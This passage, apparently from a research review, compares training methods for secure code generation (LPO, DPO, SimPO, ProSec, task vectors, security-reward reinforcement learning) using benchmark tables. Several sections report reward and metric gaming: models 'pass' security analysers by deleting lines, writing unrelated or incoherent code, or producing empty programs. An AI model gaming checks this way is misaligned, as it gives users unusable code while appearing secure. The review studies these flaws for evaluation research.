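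$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{N_c}\sum_{t} m_t^{c}\, \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) - \frac{\beta}{N_r}\sum_{t} m_t^{r}\, \log \pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})$$

and the loss combines SimPO's comparison with a supervised term on the remaining tokens of the secure version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha \sum_t (1-m_t^{c})\, \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t})$$

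The researchers set $\beta$ to 10, $\gamma$ to 5.4 and $\alpha$ to 0.05. For the SQL pair, the margin is $10 \times (-0.06 + 0.03) = -0.3$, and only the six differing tokens in each version affect it. Before this stage, the researchers use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to write a short explanation of the likely flaw and then the secure code. The explanation is the same for both versions, so its mask is 0.

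These settings strongly penalize the vulnerable tokens. Even if every marked token in the secure version had a probability of 1, the margin could reach 5.4 only if the summed log-probability of the vulnerable version's marked tokens, divided by the total number of tokens in the program, fell to −0.54. With 16% of the tokens marked, that is an average log-probability of about −3.5 per marked token, or a probability of 3%. The supervised term doesn't cover the marked tokens of the secure version, so likelihood displacement could still make the secure code less probable. The study doesn't report the log-probabilities needed to check this.

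The method also treats missing checks differently from faulty lines. If a repair only adds code, the vulnerable version has no marked tokens, so the second sum is zero and the margin can never be positive. The comparison term then can't fall below 5.4, and the pair keeps a weight above 0.99 throughout training. LPO therefore amounts to supervised training on the added check for these pairs.

The table gives the share of programs with at least one warning from CodeQL or Bandit on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks that tend to produce flawed code. DPO, SimPO and LPO all start from the model produced by the supervised stage.

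| Model | Before | Supervised stage | DPO | SimPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 11.4% |

The supervised stage roughly halved the number of warnings. DPO and SimPO then changed that number little, while LPO halved it again for three of the four models. On HumanEval-X, a set of ordinary programming tasks, three models solved about as many problems after LPO as after the supervised stage, but Mistral's score fell from 37.1% to 28.7%.

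The mask may not explain the whole difference between SimPO and LPO, because the SimPO runs also used a beta of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, had no supervised term and may have used a lower learning rate. A fairer comparison is with an LPO run that also had no supervised term and used SimPO's beta and $\gamma$. On StarCoder2, this run reduced warnings to 8.0%, compared with 32.0% for SimPO, so the mask does seem to have a strong effect. However, the same run solved only 27.4% of the HumanEval-X problems, compared with 38.3% for SimPO. The researchers found that models trained without the supervised term tend to write incoherent code, which the analysers can mistake for secure code.

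Whole-sequence training can also work, since SimPO made a large difference on ProSec's pairs. In the DiSCo experiments, whole-sequence training barely changed the models after the supervised stage, which may reflect weak settings as much as diluted signals.

### Code that looks safe because it doesn't work

Both studies measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. The LPO study also prompted the model to start with its security explanation on the security tasks, but to go straight to the code on the ordinary tasks. The functionality scores therefore don't show whether the programs that the analysers approved actually worked.

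In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), Dai, Xu and Tao tested four earlier techniques. They checked the same programs for both security and functionality, using three static analysers and two language models to find vulnerabilities. The techniques often improved security by deleting the vulnerable lines or writing code unrelated to the task. CodeQL, which most earlier studies relied on, missed several vulnerabilities.

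A better measure is secure-pass@1, the share of a task's generated programs that pass every functional test and the security check, averaged over tasks. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare several methods on CodeGuard+, a benchmark with unit tests and a CodeQL check for each task. One of these methods, DeepGuard, uses extra network modules to guide generation. DeepGuard had the following results with StarCoder2 3B.

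| | Passes the security check | Works | Both (secure-pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 67.9% | 89.4% | 61.2% |
| With DeepGuard | 99.2% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

By the security check alone, DeepGuard almost solved the problem. By the joint measure, it made the model slightly worse.

ProSec fared worse still in a later test. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, gave each program a functionality score between 0 and 1, counted it as zero if the program failed the security check, and took the average. They call the result the effective safety rate. These are their figures for CodeLlama 7B on CyberSecEval:

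| | Passes the security check | Functionality | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.5% | 36.3% | 21.0% |
| SafeCoder | 79.1% | 25.9% | 18.7% |
| ProSec | 77.0% | 13.9% | 9.6% |

ProSec and SafeCoder also lowered the effective safety rate of two Qwen2.5-Coder models. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code worked, and Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. But the results were in the same direction on CWEval, which does run tests. ProSec lowered CodeLlama's effective safety rate on that benchmark from 19.0% to 13.6%.

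This doesn't contradict the functionality results of Xu and colleagues. In the same re-test, CodeLlama solved 26.0% of ordinary problems at the first attempt both before and after ProSec. The damage appeared on the security tasks and in the ten-attempt score on ordinary problems, which fell from 57.3% to 34.8%.

### The localized loss and DPO in other hands

Wang and colleagues also ran the best independent test of LPO. They trained six code models on 803 pairs from real patches, with the original study's values for $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ but without the security explanations. The test had 17 tasks covering the same nine CWE categories as the training data. The table shows secure-pass@1.

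| Model | Before | SafeCoder | LPO | LPO with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 66.5% | 77.9% | 70.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0% | 75.3% | 80.2% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.6% | 69.4% | 63.1% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.1% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2% | 64.5% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 58.2% | 68.0% | 64.2% | 70.6% |

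LPO alone raised the scores of five models and lowered the score of one, with an average gain of 6 points, or about one task out of 17. SafeCoder did better than LPO on four of the six models, although it trained on a larger dataset of its own. So the loss seems useful, but much less than the original study suggests. Some of the original gain may have come from DiSCo's broader coverage and the security explanations.

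The last column adds a step called task-vector arithmetic. Wang and colleagues train a second copy of the model with the labels reversed, so that it learns to prefer vulnerable code. The difference between a trained model's weights and the original weights is its task vector. They add the secure model's vector to the original weights and subtract 1.5 times the vulnerable model's vector:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - 1.5\,\tau_{\text{insec}}$$

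This improved on plain LPO for all six models, by 11 points on average. Wang and colleagues also compared the directions of the two vectors. After ordinary supervised training, their cosine similarity was 0.33 to 0.77, presumably because both models had mostly learned the format and style of the dataset. After LPO, it was between −0.73 and 0.03. The method itself accounts for some of this drop, since the two LPO models train on opposite comparisons. The lower similarity still helps explain why subtraction works better with LPO, as there is less shared coding skill to remove by accident.

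DPO has had similarly mixed effects on other qualities of code. In the York University thesis *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Sivapiran (2026) trained five models and their instruction-tuned versions on pairs that each model had generated itself. A language model then scored their code from 0 to 10 on instruction following, readability, efficiency, style and explanation. DPO raised the average score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B from 5.42 to 6.53. The average scores of the other four instruction-tuned models rose or fell by at most 0.16.

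The thesis reports larger relative gains for models without instruction tuning, but these models started from very low scores. CodeLlama improved by 75% with a method related to IPO, rising from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. With DPO it reached 0.75, slightly less than the 0.77 it already had after the supervised stage. None of the five scores measured security, for which Sivapiran optimised the prompts instead of training the models.

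### Training with an explicit security reward

The alternative to fixed pairs is reinforcement learning with a security reward. Wu and colleagues argue that static analysers are too slow to supply this reward, cover a limited set of weaknesses and often need code that compiles. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge security instead. The model reasons about a program and then predicts whether it contains the one CWE that the training task specifies. On four test sets, it found 81% of the vulnerable programs, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Its combined score was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's.

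A reward for security alone would favour an empty program. Wu and colleagues therefore compare each new program with the one that the model wrote for the same task before training. The full reward is

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Here $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for correct formatting, and $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for larger changes. The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1.

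| Program | Reward |
|---|---|
| No flaw found, similar length, structural similarity 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Flaw found, similar length | 2 |
| Empty, so no flaw found | −3 |

An empty program therefore gets a lower reward than a vulnerable one. But the reward is computed without checking whether the code works, on the assumption that a program resembling the original behaves the same way, including any mistakes.

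Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, reward individual tokens, much as LPO restricts its comparison to some tokens. They first use supervised training to teach the model to find and repair flaws, using real vulnerable code that DeepSeek-R1 had repaired. In the reinforcement learning stage, a teacher model marks the tokens in each new program that implement a protection, and each marked token receives a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it spreads a penalty over the whole program. Their formula doesn't cap the total bonus, so a program with twice as many protective tokens receives twice the bonus. That could encourage needless protection like that which GPT-4o added to DiSCo.

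Every result in the next table combines security with functionality. Wu and colleagues give partial credit for functionality, while the other two studies count only working programs, so the table shows the change within each test but can't be used to rank the methods. The base model in every row is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO on 803 pairs (Wang and colleagues) | CodeGuard+, 17 tasks | 60.0% | 80.2% |
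| ProSec (Wu and colleagues) | CyberSecEval and CWEval | 32.5% | 20.5% |
| Vulnerability reward model (Wu and colleagues) | CyberSecEval and CWEval | 32.5% | 35.8% |
| Token-level rewards (Quan and colleagues) | CWEval, C and C++ | 28.9% | 38.5% |
| Token-level rewards (Quan and colleagues) | CWEval, Python | 45.0% | 54.2% |

The most informative comparison is between the ProSec row and the one below it, because both come from the same test. In that test, ProSec lost 12 points and the vulnerability reward gained 3. The vulnerability reward also gained 2 points with CodeLlama and 3.5 with the smaller Qwen model. These gains are modest, but they come with little or no loss of functionality. When Wu and colleagues removed the judge's verdict from the reward, most of the improvement on Qwen 7B disappeared, so the improvement didn't come only from staying close to the original programs.

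The most relevant comparison for the token-level method is ordinary PPO on the same base model, which scored 26.9% on C and C++ and 45.8% on Python. PPO therefore barely changed the model's scores. Most of the C and C++ scores are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the token-level method's lead over the untrained model in those languages is about five programs.

These results favour explicit rewards over fixed pairs, but they don't isolate the effect of reward type. The vulnerability reward scores new programs throughout training and penalises large changes in length, while ProSec trains on a fixed dataset without a length penalty. Nobody has yet trained the same model on the same tasks, once with an implicit security reward and once with an explicit one, and compared the working, secure programs that result.

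### Weaknesses that were not in the training data

No dataset covers every kind of flaw, so a trained model has to handle some it hasn't seen. It may handle them poorly, because implicit rewards are sensitive to particular tokens, and a placeholder in an SQL query has little in common with a check on an array index.

The LPO study tested this by removing from DiSCo every CWE category that occurs in two of its benchmarks. StarCoder2, trained on the remaining pairs, wrote flagged code in 16.6% of cases on SecurityEval, compared with 11.4% after training on the full dataset and 56.3% before training. On the other benchmark, the figures were 18.5%, 12.6% and 65.8%. Most of the reduction in flagged code therefore remained. But the supervised stage alone had removed much of the flagged code in the main experiment, and the study doesn't report a supervised model trained on the reduced data. The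 result therefore shows that the whole procedure transfers to other categories, but doesn't show whether the localized comparison does. As with the main results, nobody checked whether the unflagged programs worked.

Wang and colleagues did check this, using 12 tasks in four categories absent from their training pairs. With LPO and subtraction, secure-pass@1 rose for all six models, by 2 to 39 points. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, came mainly from an increase in the share of programs that worked, from 41.7% to 80.8%. The security rate among working programs rose only from 88.0% to 93.8%. For StarCoder2 7B, that security rate fell from 98.3% to 81.2%, and the small overall gain came entirely from writing more code that worked.

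One of the four categories, CWE-119, also overlaps with the training categories. It covers buffer errors in general, including the out-of-bounds reads and writes in the training data. One of its test tasks asks for the value at a user-specified position in an array, which is almost the same as a test task for out-of-bounds reads. The other three categories are better tests of transfer, but three tasks per category are too few to show much about any one of them.
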